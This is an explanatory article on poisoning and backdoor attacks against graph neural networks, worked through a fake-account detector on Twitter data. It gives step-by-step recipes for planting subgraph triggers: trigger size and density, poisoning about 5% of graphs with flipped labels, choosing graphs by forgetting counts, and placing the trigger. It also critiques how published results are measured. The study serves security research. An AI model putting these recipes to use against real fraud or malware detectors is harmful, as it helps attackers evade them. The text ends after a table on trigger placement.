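# Poisoning graph neural networks with injected subgraphs, compared with node injection and pretraining-stage attacks

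## Graph neural networks and the attacker who supplies training data

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that operates on graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges joining some of them. It computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining it with the vectors of the node's neighbours, then uses these vectors to predict a label for a node or for the whole graph. Researchers use GNNs for tasks such as drug discovery, fraud detection and malware analysis. The training data can come from people the model's owner does not know, some of whom may have a stake in what the model learns. An attack that changes a model's training data is a poisoning attack. It can plant a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. A subgraph trigger is a small set of nodes and edges, sometimes with node features, that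 activates a backdoor.

In fake-account detection, for example, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, built one graph for each of 1,481 labelled Twitter users. Each graph contains the user, the user's followers and the accounts the user follows, with an edge between any two accounts that follow each other, and is labelled "fake" or "genuine". The average graph has 63 nodes, and about half of all possible pairs of nodes share an edge. Whoever runs the fake accounts wants the classifier to predict "genuine" for them.

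### From a network of contacts to a label

Two matrices describe such a graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with $A_{ij}=1$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ share an edge and $A_{ij}=0$ otherwise. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers per node. For an account, these numbers might be its age or number of posts. Zhang and colleagues used only the node's degree, its number of edges, so rewiring edges in their data also changes the features.

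Message passing is the step in which each node's vector takes in those of its neighbours, and the network repeats it once per layer. In the notation of Dai, Zhao and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), layer $k$ computes

$$\mathbf{h}_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}^{(k)}\Big(\mathbf{h}_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}^{(k-1)}\big(\{\mathbf{h}_u^{(k-1)} : u \in \mathcal{N}(v)\}\big)\Big),$$

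where $\mathbf{h}_v^{(k)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $k$, $\mathcal{N}(v)$ is the set of its neighbours, and the starting vector $\mathbf{h}_v^{(0)}$ is the node's row in $X$. AGGREGATE can be as simple as an average. Suppose an account has three contacts with degrees 4, 10 and 40: the average is 18. If it swaps the contact of degree 4 for one of degree 61, the average rises to 37, although the account's own row in $X$ has not changed at all. After $k$ layers a node's vector depends on everything within $k$ edges of it. COMBINE contains weights that training adjusts, and the network uses the same weights at every node, so an association that it learns from one neighbourhood applies to any other that looks similar.

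To label a whole graph, the network first combines the node vectors, however many there are, into one vector of fixed length. The survey writes this step, called pooling, as $\mathbf{h}^G = \text{READOUT}(\{\mathbf{h}_v^{(K)} : v \in G\})$, where $K$ is the last layer and READOUT is typically an average or a maximum over the nodes. A final classifier maps $\mathbf{h}^G$ to a label. With averaging, each account's vector in a 63-node graph has a weight of 1/63, and the account also affects the graph's vector through what it has already passed on to its neighbours.

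The training data are pairs $(G_1,y_1),\dots,(G_N,y_N)$ of graphs and labels. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, is large when the model gives little probability to the recorded label. Gradient descent moves the parameters $\theta$ in small steps that reduce the loss on random batches. This procedure treats a label planted by an attacker the same way as any other label.

### One graph per sample, or one graph for all samples

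The Twitter task is graph classification, in which a training sample is a whole graph with its label. A platform could also keep its entire user base as one graph and predict a label for each account, which is node classification. Only some of the nodes have known labels, and a training sample is one such node together with its neighbourhood in the graph. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses one notation for both tasks, treating the training data as a set of graphs that has only one member in node classification.

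How far a poisoned sample's effect spreads depends on which of the two tasks the model performs. Zhang and colleagues trained on 987 of the Twitter graphs. If an attacker rewires one of them, the node vectors in the other 986 do not directly change, because message passing never crosses between graphs. The poisoned graph affects how the model classifies the others only by changing $\theta$ during training. In a single shared network, altering one account can change the vectors of all accounts within $k$ edges of it, even before training updates $\theta$.

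Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, built their attack, Nettack, on this coupling. They separate the target node, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can alter. In what they call an influencer attack, the target is not one of the attacker nodes. For example, a fraudster hijacks a few accounts and edits them so that the model misclassifies another account the fraudster does not control. In their experiments, a few changes made classification of the target nodes much worse, even though a prediction that draws on many nodes might have been harder to disturb than one that draws on a single input. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning* (2024) cites the same coupling as a reason why defending graphs is harder than defending images.

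### Poisoning and evasion

An evasion attack changes only the input given to an already trained model. The survey by Dai and colleagues puts evasion and poisoning of node classifiers into one formula:

$$\min_{\hat{G}\in\Phi(G)} \sum_{v\in V_T} \ell_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})_v,\, y_v\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big).$$

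The attacker looks for an altered graph $\hat{G}$, within a set $\Phi(G)$ of permitted changes, that makes the predictions for the target nodes $V_T$ as wrong as possible. The attack is evasion if the model trains on the clean graph ($G'=G$) and poisoning if it trains on the altered one ($G'=\hat{G}$). Poisoning is a much harder problem to solve because every candidate change also changes the trained parameters $\theta^*$, so in principle the attacker would have to retrain the model to measure the effect of changing each edge. In practice, attackers use a surrogate model, which they train themselves to stand in for the unknown victim. Nettack's surrogate is a two-layer GNN without its non-linear step, which makes the effect of adding or removing one edge quick to compute. Zügner and colleagues found that graphs altered against the surrogate also caused errors in other models.

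For node classification, the two kinds of attack are hard to separate. In many set-ups the unlabelled test nodes are already in the graph during training, and Zügner and colleagues point out that tampering with a test node therefore also tampers with the training data. The two are clearly distinct only where new nodes arrive after training, as when accounts sign up to a platform whose detector is already running.

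### Three aims

Some poisoning attacks try to make the model worse overall. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (2019) describes one that modifies the training graph so that the model performs worse after training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies such attacks as availability breakdown, and *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) calls them non-targeted. A fake-account detector attacked this way becomes less accurate across all accounts, which its owner may notice.

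An attacker with a narrower goal wants to make one chosen prediction wrong, for example by getting a particular fake account classified as "genuine", preferably without affecting anything else. Nettack is one such attack.

A backdoor suits an attacker who does not yet know which inputs they will want misclassified. In *Graph Neural Backdoor*, Yang, Li and Li (2024) express it as two conditions on the trained model, $f(x+\Delta)=y_t$ and $f(x)=y$. The model assigns an input $x$ with the trigger $\Delta$ to the attacker's target class $y_t$, and assigns the same input without the trigger its correct label $y$. Any fake account can then pass as genuine by building the trigger pattern into its contacts. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data, because the attacker has to insert the trigger into the training data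 to teach it to the model and into the test input to activate it.

### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what an attacker can do. For attacks on GNNs, it has to cover the attacker's power over the graph structure, node features, labels, training procedure and test input.

Papers disagree most about which changes to structure and features an attacker could realistically make. Li and colleagues want guarantees against the worst case, so they let the attacker add and delete edges and nodes and overwrite features, in any combination. Other researchers object that nobody outside the platform can edit friendships between strangers. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) raises this objection to attacks that need permission to modify existing elements of the graph, and *Node Injection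 Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already proposed registering fake accounts instead. Even that may assume too much, because a fake account can send a friend request but the target has to accept it.

A model's owner often does not have sole control over the training labels. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, observe that social networks collect many labels for malicious users from other users' reports, which an attacker can also file. Zhang and colleagues imagine a detector whose owner crowdsources the training graphs, so that a malicious contributor supplies both a graph and its label. An attacker who cannot influence labels is limited to clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned sample keeps its correct label.

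An attacker who controls the training procedure has much more power than one who only supplies training data. In Xi, Pang and colleagues' *Graph Backdoor* (2020), the attacker alters the parameters of a pretrained encoder, a GNN trained on general graph data for later reuse, and the victim adopts the altered model. Yang and colleagues tabulate dozens of attacks by whether the attacker controls samples, model or loss, but it is safer to rely on the threat models in the original papers. For example, the table lists the attacker in Dai, Lin and colleagues' paper as controlling all three, whereas in the paper itself the attacker can attach triggers and labels before training but doesn't know even the architecture of the victim's model.

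Researchers use the terms for an attacker's knowledge inconsistently. NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the training data, architecture and hyperparameters, and a black-box attacker as one who knows almost nothing and can at most query the model. Grey-box covers everything in between. In the 2022 survey by Dai and colleagues, an attacker who can read all or part of the training graph still counts as black-box if the model's parameters are hidden. Many GNN attacks described as black-box would be grey-box by NIST's definition.

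### The three measurements

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. With $T$ the test set and $m(G)$ the graph $G$ after the attacker has inserted the trigger,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{G\in T : y_G\neq y_t,\ f(m(G))=y_t\}|}{|\{G\in T : y_G\neq y_t\}|}.$$

Excluding graphs that already belong to the target class keeps correct predictions from counting as successes, but ordinary errors still count. Zhang and colleagues' unpoisoned classifier classified 19% of fake Twitter accounts with no trigger as genuine, and the corresponding figure for their Bitcoin transactions was 40%. An ASR of 50% would therefore be a considerable result on the Twitter data but a weak one on the Bitcoin data.

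Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger. An attacker who wants the owner's checks to miss the backdoor must keep the poisoned model's clean accuracy close to that of a model trained on clean data. Zhang and colleagues use "clean accuracy" only for the unpoisoned model. They call the poisoned model's accuracy on trigger-free inputs "backdoor accuracy", a term that is easy to mistake for a measure of the attack's success.

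The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered or added. Five per cent of the 987 Twitter training graphs is about 49 graphs. For node classification, the rate depends on whether the total includes all nodes or only the labelled ones. Dai, Lin and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting poisoned nodes, from 80 to 2,400 in their preliminary tests on a large citation graph. Zügner and colleagues count changed edges and feature entries, and none of these measures converts directly into another.

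### Four operations under the name "injection"

Papers on GNN attacks use "inject" for operations that require quite different access.

| Operation | Effect on the data | In the fake-account example |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting edges | The graph keeps its nodes; a new pattern replaces the edges among some of them | Some of a user's contacts drop their mutual links and form prescribed ones |
| Attaching a subgraph | The graph gains new nodes, with edges among them and at least one edge to an existing node | A small ring of fake accounts befriends a user |
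| Adding whole graphs | The dataset gains samples; existing graphs stay as they were | A contributor submits complete contact networks with labels |
| Node injection | One large graph gains nodes under the attacker's control | New accounts join the platform and link to existing users |

Zhang and colleagues inject a trigger of $t$ nodes by picking $t$ existing nodes at random and replacing the connections among them, which changes at most $t(t-1)/2$ edges and adds no nodes. Xi and colleagues also replace rather than add, but they search for the part of the graph that most resembles the trigger, so that fewer edges have to change, and they overwrite node features too. Dai, Lin and colleagues attach new nodes. *JANUS* (2025) defines structure perturbation by the condition that the altered graph has the same node set as the original, which provides a quick test for telling replacement from addition.

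Attaching a trigger to a user in one large network is mechanically a form of node injection. In a backdoor attack, the new nodes form a pattern that the model learns to associate with the target class, and the attacker attaches such a pattern again at test time. Most node injection attacks, however, use no trigger, and the added nodes do damage through the messages they send to their neighbours or by corrupting the training data.

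An attack can both add whole graphs and overwrite edges. NIST's definition of data poisoning covers both inserting and modifying training samples. A malicious contributor may well overwrite edges in a private copy of a contact network and then submit it, which gives the dataset's owner an extra sample without changing any graph already in the dataset. This requires much less access than editing other people's graphs.

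Even the term "subgraph injection" means different things in different papers. *LiSA* (Zhang, Dai and Yoshioka, 2025) uses it for adding a subgraph to one large graph without connecting it to any existing node. The subgraph is designed to make the platform's own link recommender propose the connections, so the attacker does not need users to accept its friend requests. The attack has no target class, and its "attack success rate" is the share of victim nodes that the model misclassifies in any way. This rate is therefore not comparable with a backdoor's ASR. In *GraphCloak* (2023), a method for protecting graph data from unauthorised use, "subgraph injection poisoning" ties a distinctive subgraph to each correct class. A model trained on this data relies on the planted subgraphs and performs badly on test graphs that lack them.

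## How a small share of poisoned graphs changes the classifier

The simplest subgraph backdoor needs no optimisation and no access to the victim's model. The attacker puts the same small pattern into a few training graphs and gives them all the same label, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that label during ordinary training. Zhang and colleagues released this attack in 2020 and published it in 2021, and *Backdoor Attacks on Discrete Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) credits them with the first backdoor attack on graph classification.

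### The attack on the Twitter data, step by step

The attacker first chooses the trigger's number of nodes $t$ and its density $\rho$, the share of its node pairs that have an edge. Zhang and colleagues usually draw the edges with the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins each pair of nodes independently with probability $\rho$. By default, they set the density to 0.8 and the trigger's size to 20% of the average graph's node count, rounded up. Twitter graphs average 63.1 nodes, so the trigger has 13 nodes. These form 78 pairs, and at density 0.8 about 62 of them have an edge.

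Next, the attacker selects 5% of the training graphs at random, about 49 of the 987. In each one, the attacker picks 13 nodes at random and replaces the edges among them with the trigger's edges. The edges between those 13 nodes and the rest of the graph don't change.

The attacker then labels all 49 graphs "genuine", the target class. The attacker draws these graphs without regard to their original labels, and 498 of the 987 training graphs were already genuine, so about half of the poisoned graphs keep a correct label. Only about 24 graphs, or 2.4% of the training set, get a false label.

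The owner trains the classifier on this data in the usual way. When the attacker later inserts the same 13-node pattern into a fake account's contact network, the classifier will probably predict "genuine".

Each poisoned graph changes very little. A graph with 63 nodes has 1,953 node pairs, and the trigger covers 78 of them, or 4%. Many of those pairs already match the trigger. About 52% of node pairs in the Twitter graphs share an edge, so if the 13 nodes are typical, the attacker adds about 30 edges and removes about 8, changing 2% of all pairs. Each of the 13 nodes gains a net three edges or so, on top of an average of 32. The number of changes may matter less to a real fraudster than their location, because the 13 accounts are a random selection of a user's contacts and the fraudster would have to control the links among all of them.

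### Why the network learns the trigger

Let $P$ be the set of poisoned training graphs, $m(G)$ the graph $G$ with the trigger inserted, and $y_t$ the target class. The training loss then splits into a clean part and a poisoned part:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{i\notin P}\ell\big(f_\theta(G_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{i\in P}\ell\big(f_\theta(m(G_i)),\,y_t\big)\Big].$$

The difficult graphs in the poisoned sum are the 24 fake accounts labelled "genuine". Apart from the trigger, they look like the other 465 or so fake accounts in the training set, which are still labelled correctly. The network could memorise each of the 24 with a separate adjustment, but each adjustment may cause errors on similar fake accounts in the clean sum. It could also raise the score for "genuine" whenever the trigger is present. This single adjustment fits all the poisoned graphs and adds almost nothing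 to the clean sum, provided that clean graphs rarely contain the trigger. Gradient descent tends towards this solution because the trigger pushes the weights in the same direction in every poisoned graph, while features peculiar to individual graphs push in different directions and partly cancel out.

A false label also adds more to the cross-entropy loss than a correct one. Suppose the network gives the true class of every graph a probability of 0.7, which is close to its accuracy on Twitter. The loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ for a graph with a correct label and $-\ln 0.3 = 1.20$ for a graph with a false one. The attacker's 24 false labels account for 8% of the total loss. If the probability is 0.9, they account for 35%. Their share of the loss grows as the network fits the correctly labeled graphs better.

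This explanation is based on what training should do. Zhang and colleagues give a shorter version of it and did not examine what the trained network had learned. When they generated a new random trigger for each graph, with the same size and density, the attack success rate was 81%, compared with 82% for a fixed trigger. This suggests that the network learned something less specific than a particular shape.

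Graphs in the Bitcoin data average fewer than 12 nodes, so the default trigger has only three, and at density 0.8 it is usually a triangle or a path of two edges. A transaction's graph contains a triangle whenever two of its neighbours also exchange bitcoin with each other. Because the pattern is so common, a classifier that relies on it will make errors on clean graphs.

*Stealthy Yet Effective* (2025) identifies rare subgraphs and flipped labels as the two main reasons anomaly detectors can easily pick out poisoned graphs. Both also make the trigger easy to learn.

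### Poisoned training data and the trigger, separately and together

Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of carrying out only half of the attack. The table gives the share of test graphs from other classes that the classifier assigned to the target class. COLLAB contains 5,000 collaboration networks, each centered on one researcher, and the task is to predict which of three fields of physics that researcher works in.

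| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Poisoned training data only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Trigger at test time only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Both | 78% | 82% | 75% |

On Twitter, each part of the attack has little effect alone. Without an attack, 19% of fake accounts pass as genuine. Poisoning the training data raises that share by 9 percentage points, and inserting the trigger into test graphs raises it by 5. If the two effects simply added up, the share would be 33%. With both, it is 82%, and the extra 49 points are the best evidence in the paper that the network learned to respond to the trigger.

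The same calculation leaves 22 points for Bitcoin and only 11 for COLLAB. On COLLAB, a classifier trained on clean data already assigns 52% of triggered graphs to the target class. Poisoning adds another 23 points, bringing the ASR to 75%, so a good part of the ASR comes from the trigger's effect on any classifier, poisoned or not.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the increases in the two middle rows to a general loss of accuracy. When there are only two classes, a classifier that gets a fake account wrong must label it "genuine". COLLAB has three classes, but the target class is the largest, with 1,589 of the 3,321 training graphs, so the classifier tends to choose it when it makes a mistake.

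Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The Bitcoin test set has 110 illicit transactions, so the rise from 40% to 45% amounts to only five or six of them. The rise from 19% to 82% on Twitter amounts to about 154 of 245 accounts, far too many to be due to chance.

### Correcting the attack success rate for its baseline

If $b$ is the share of the same test graphs that the classifier would assign to the target class anyway, a simple correction is

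$$\text{ASR}_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{\text{ASR}-b}{1-b}.$$

It gives the share of the remaining graphs that the attack moved into the target class, assuming that graphs already misclassified into that class would stay there under attack. Two choices of $b$ are reasonable. Using the rate with no attack measures the attacker's overall gain, while using the rate when the trigger is added only at test time measures the gain from poisoning.

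| | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR as reported | 78% | 82% | 75% |
| Corrected for the rate with no attack | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Corrected for the rate with the trigger only | 55% | 76% | 48% |

The reported rates are within 7 points of each other, but by the last measure the attack on Twitter was much more successful than the attack on COLLAB. (The corrected figures are calculated from Zhang and colleagues' results. The paper gives the baselines without applying a correction.)

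Papers that report no baseline are harder to interpret. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning*, tested several attacks on NCI1, a set of 4,110 molecules in two classes. Their clean model, a graph convolutional network (GCN), which is a common and fairly simple type of GNN, classified 73% of molecules correctly. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the two classes, an attack that did nothing would have an ASR of 27%. One comparison attack hides random features of random nodes, which leaves hardly any consistent pattern to learn, yet it reached an ASR of 51%.

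Zhang and colleagues ran their control experiment only on GIN, a GNN that sums the vectors of a node's neighbours. They repeated the full attack on the Twitter dataset with two other models, SAGPool and HGP-SL, which discard some of the nodes before they label the graph. This step could remove part of the trigger.

| | GIN | SAGPool | HGP-SL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without poisoning | 71% | 69% | 72% |
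| Clean accuracy after poisoning | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| ASR | 82% | 81% | 84% |

The attack works about equally well on all three models, which fits its design, since the attacker chooses both the trigger and the graphs without considering the victim's architecture. The models also have similar accuracy, so their baselines are probably similar, though the paper doesn't report them for SAGPool or HGP-SL.

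### How few poisoned graphs are enough

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) rises with the poisoning rate. Later papers find that most of the rise occurs at low poisoning rates. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) presents TRAP, which flips edges instead of planting a fixed subgraph. Its ASR rises steeply as the share of poisoned training graphs increases from 1% to 5%, then barely changes between 5% and 7%.

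Other attacks level off even sooner. The one in *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2025), which leaves all labels correct, reached an ASR of 97.8% on AIDS, a set of molecules, with 1% of the training graphs poisoned, and 98.8% with 7%. An earlier attack, in *A semantic backdoor attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* (2023), uses as its trigger a kind of node that already occurs in the data, so some test graphs activate the backdoor without being modified. It reached about 99.9% with less than 5% of the training graphs poisoned. The exception was ENZYMES, a set of 600 proteins in six classes, where the attack needed a rate of 5% to reach its maximum and accuracy fell by about 7 points.

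High poisoning rates seem to add little to an attack's success. When *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (2024) lowered the rate from 20% to 10%, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed roughly the same and rose slightly for some attacks.

The percentage of poisoned graphs is a poor measure of the attacker's work because the number of graphs it represents depends on the size of the dataset. Five per cent is about 22 graphs in Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin data but 166 in COLLAB. Someone who contributes to a crowdsourced dataset controls how many graphs they submit, but the poisoning rate also depends on how many everyone else submits.

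There are arguments for both measures. In the loss above, the rate determines how much weight the poisoned part has against the clean part. The count affects whether the trigger is the cheaper solution, because a network can memorise three odd graphs fairly easily but would have more trouble with three hundred. Neither measure predicts success well across datasets. Wang and colleagues tested the fixed random subgraph on four datasets, using a GCN and a poisoning rate of 10% throughout:

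| | Poisoned graphs (approx.) | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES | 45 | 53% |
| PROTEINS | 83 | 73% |
| NCI1 | 308 | 73% |
| Mutagenicity | 325 | 77% |

NCI1 had almost four times as many poisoned graphs as PROTEINS and the same attack success rate. All four success rates are below the 82% that Zhang and colleagues reached with 49 Twitter graphs. These datasets differ in graph size, number of classes and difficulty, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the number of poisoned graphs. A cleaner test would cut one dataset to several sizes and hold first the number of poisoned graphs constant, then the poisoning rate.

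For node classification, Dai and colleagues varied the number of poisoned nodes in a single citation graph from 80 to 480. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the number of poisoned nodes for every attack they compared. Their own attack, which selects which nodes to poison, had its largest lead over the others when the fewest nodes were poisoned.

### Choosing which graphs to poison

Zhang and colleagues pick the graphs to poison at random. Wang and colleagues argue that this wastes part of the budget, because some poisoned graphs teach the network much more than others. They look for the useful ones by counting forgetting events. A forgetting event occurs when the network assigns a poisoned graph to the target class after one pass through the training data and fails to do so after the next. For poisoned graph $n$ and $R$ passes, the count is

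$$F_n=\sum_{r=1}^{R-1}\mathbb{I}\big(\hat{y}_n^{\,r}=y_t \ \text{and}\ \hat{y}_n^{\,r+1}\neq y_t\big),$$

where $\hat{y}_n^{\,r}$ is the prediction after pass $r$ and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A graph that the network never forgets is easy to fit and probably has little influence on where it draws the boundary between classes. In a test on PROTEINS, 38% of the samples had at least one forgetting event.

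The attacker prepares a poisoned copy of every training graph, draws a random subset of the permitted size, and trains a surrogate model on it. The attacker then swaps the graphs with the lowest counts for new ones drawn at random and trains again, for up to 40 rounds. Each round replaces half of the subset at first, then fewer graphs after a clear rise in ASR and more when ASR has barely changed. If ASR falls by more than 5 points, the attacker goes back to the previous subset. At the end, the attacker keeps the subset with the highest ASR.

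Wang and colleagues also replace the planted subgraph with one of three rules for editing each graph, adapted from data augmentation, which enlarges a training set with altered copies. The first rule adds edges between the most similar unconnected nodes and removes edges between the least similar connected ones, with at most two additions and two removals per graph. The second removes edges at random, favoring those between low-degree nodes. The third hides 15% of the features of the 30% of nodes with the lowest degree. The poisoned graphs then share the effects of the same kind of edit rather than a common subgraph.

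With 10% of the NCI1 training graphs poisoned, the similarity rule combined with the full selection method reached an ASR of 98% on a GCN, against 73% for the fixed subgraph. Most of that gap comes from the new trigger, since the same rule with randomly chosen graphs reached 89%. Selection added the other 9 points. An older selection method, which replaces a constant share of the subset in each round, reached 91%. Across all four datasets and two model types, the full method beat random choice by 3 to 10 points. Some of this lead may come from keeping the best of up to 40 attempts, while random choice used a single draw.

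The attack can require far fewer poisoned graphs. On NCI1, all three rules did better at a poisoning rate of 2%, or about 62 graphs, than the fixed subgraph did at 10%, or about 308. But the selection method requires access to the entire training set, to make the poisoned copies and train the surrogate. The malicious contributor in Zhang and colleagues' scenario sees only their own submissions, so they could use the new triggers but not the selection method as described.

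Attacks that keep labels correct also use this idea. *Boosting clean label backdoor attacks on graph classification* picks graphs that the model often forgets or classifies with low confidence.

### Damage without a trigger

Poisoned graphs also affect inputs that contain no trigger. In Zhang and colleagues' control experiment, fake Twitter accounts made no changes to their contacts, yet poisoning alone raised the share that passed as genuine from 19% to 28%. Overall accuracy fell less, from 71% to either 67% or 69%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. Given the 245 fake and 249 genuine accounts in the test set, these figures imply that all of the loss was on fake accounts, while accuracy on genuine accounts did not fall and may have risen slightly. An owner who checked the two classes separately would have a better chance of noticing the attack.

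An attacker can also aim for general damage from the start. In *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks*, Dineen, Haque and Bielskas (2021) trained a program by trial and error to choose 10 of 150 training graphs and insert a random subgraph of 10 nodes into each, rewarding it for the drop in test accuracy. The program did modestly better than choosing the 10 graphs at random. The evidence is thin, because the data are artificial graphs in eight simple shapes, such as circles and stars, and with only 30 test graphs a single error moves accuracy by more than 3 percentage points. The attack did far less damage on much larger graphs, of 1,500 to 2,000 nodes, when the inserted subgraphs stayed the same size.

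*GraphCloak* has stronger results, but in its main experiments every training graph contains the subgraph planted for its class. This lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85% to 62% on COLLAB and from 71% to 41% on PROTEINS. Other combinations of model and dataset lost only about 5 points. When only 80% of the training graphs contained planted subgraphs, accuracy on IMDB-BINARY, a set of film-collaboration networks, fell from 78% to 63%, almost as low as with full poisoning. In general, though, accuracy recovered sharply when part of the training set was left clean.

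These results support the explanation that the backdoor relies on an easily learned feature, and they also help explain why it leaves clean accuracy mostly intact. If every training graph carries a planted pattern that reveals its class, the network can fit the data without learning much else. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, 95% of the graphs carry no trigger, so the network still has to learn what distinguishes fake accounts from genuine ones.

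In node classification, a small amount of trigger-free poisoning can do more harm, perhaps because each changed edge affects many nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* reports that changing 5% of the edges in CiteSeer, a citation network, made GNNs less accurate than a classifier that ignores the graph. In a control similar to Zhang and colleagues', weights trained on the clean graph worked almost as well on the altered graph, while weights trained on the altered graph performed badly even on the clean one. The damage therefore comes from training on the altered edges.

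## Shape, size and placement of fixed triggers

A fixed trigger is a single subgraph that the attacker copies into every poisoned graph and later into the test inputs. The attacker chooses how many nodes and edges it has, how the edges are arranged, and where to put it in the host graph.

### Size and density

The size of a trigger is its number of nodes $t$. If it has $e$ edges, its density is

$$\rho=\frac{2e}{t(t-1)},$$

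which is 0.8 for the 13-node trigger that Zhang and colleagues used on Twitter.

The attack success rate (ASR) rose with both the size and density of the trigger. When the trigger grew from 20% to 30% of the average graph's node count, the ASR on Twitter rose from 82% to 90%, and clean accuracy was still only 3 points below that of the unpoisoned model. The larger trigger has 19 nodes, so the attacker overwrites 171 node pairs instead of 78.

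The highest possible density is 1, where every node has an edge to every other. Zhang and colleagues decided against such complete subgraphs because a dataset's owner could search for them. Where large complete subgraphs rarely occur naturally, the search would identify the poisoned graphs.

### Three ways to draw the pattern

For a given size and density, the attacker can arrange the trigger's edges in many ways. Zhang and colleagues compared the Erdős–Rényi model, which treats each pair of nodes independently, with two other random-graph generators.

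The small-world model starts with a ring in which each node is connected to its $k$ nearest neighbours, where $k=\lceil (t-1)\rho\rceil$. It then rewires each edge with a set probability, moving one end to a random node. The result can have tightly knit neighbourhoods and a few long-range links, like many social networks.

The preferential-attachment model starts with $k$ unconnected nodes and adds the others one at a time. Each new node connects to $k$ existing nodes and is more likely to connect to those that already have many edges, so a few nodes end up with far more edges than the rest. A trigger with $t$ nodes has $k(t-k)$ edges, which is at most $t^2/4$, so a 13-node trigger cannot have a density above about 0.54. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the generators at a density of 0.4 instead of their usual 0.8.

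Erdős–Rényi triggers had the highest ASR on all three datasets. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the other two generators produce patterns too similar to those in real networks, making them harder for the GNN to associate with the target class. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it well. The Bitcoin trigger has only three nodes, too few for small-world structure to be meaningful. They also set the small-world model to move each edge with probability 0.8, which destroys most of its starting ring and leaves something close to a random graph.

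A shortage of edges does not seem to explain the ranking, at least for preferential attachment. With 13 nodes and a density of 0.4, the formula for $k$ rounds up to 4, which gives 36 edges, compared with an average of 31 for Erdős–Rényi. It is less clear whether the ranking would hold at higher densities. Twitter and COLLAB graphs have an average density above 0.5, so a trigger with a density of 0.4 typically removes more edges than it adds.

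### Density matters more than the exact shape

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the trigger's density at 0.3 and deleted random edges from the Twitter graphs to vary their average density from 0.1 to 0.5. The ASR generally fell as the graphs became denser, with a dip at 0.3, where the graphs and the trigger had the same density.

The dip makes sense because degree was the only node feature in these data. When the densities match, overwriting the edges among 13 random nodes changes which nodes they join but leaves the number of edges about the same on average, so the GNN receives almost the same numbers as before. The overall downward trend is harder to interpret, because deleting edges also removes information about whether an account is fake. A less accurate classifier would assign more fake accounts to the target class with or without a trigger.

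A new random pattern for each Twitter graph worked almost as well as a fixed one (81% against 82%), which also suggests that density matters more than shape. The random patterns share their size and, roughly, their number of edges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they are structurally similar and may even be isomorphic (the same shape with the nodes in a different order), but isomorphic patterns must be very rare here, since more than two million different shapes have 13 nodes and 62 edges. The arrangement of the edges probably still has some effect, given the differences between the three generators. An owner who looks for one exact subgraph repeated across the training set could completely miss an attack that uses a new pattern for each graph.

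An attacker can also choose a trigger from motifs, which are small patterns that recur in a set of graphs, such as triangles in a friendship network. Counting motifs in clean graphs would show which ones are rare enough for a GNN to associate with the target class. Combining a trigger with poisoned training data helped the attacker less on Bitcoin, where the trigger is in effect a common motif, than on Twitter. This fits the idea that common motifs make weaker triggers, although the two datasets differ in many other ways. A proper test would vary how often a motif occurs in the clean data while keeping its size and density fixed. Rare motifs also have a drawback for the attacker, because rare subgraphs are one of the two signs of poisoning that *Stealthy Yet Effective* identifies.

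### Where in the graph the trigger goes

Zhang and colleagues normally choose the trigger's nodes at random. They also tried the nodes with the most edges, those with the fewest, and the group most densely connected to each other. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each choice.

| Placement | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random nodes | 78% | 82% | 76% |
| Highest degree | 78% | 68% | 76% |
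| Lowest degree | 83% | 55% | 74% |
| Densest group | 82% | 28% | 76% |

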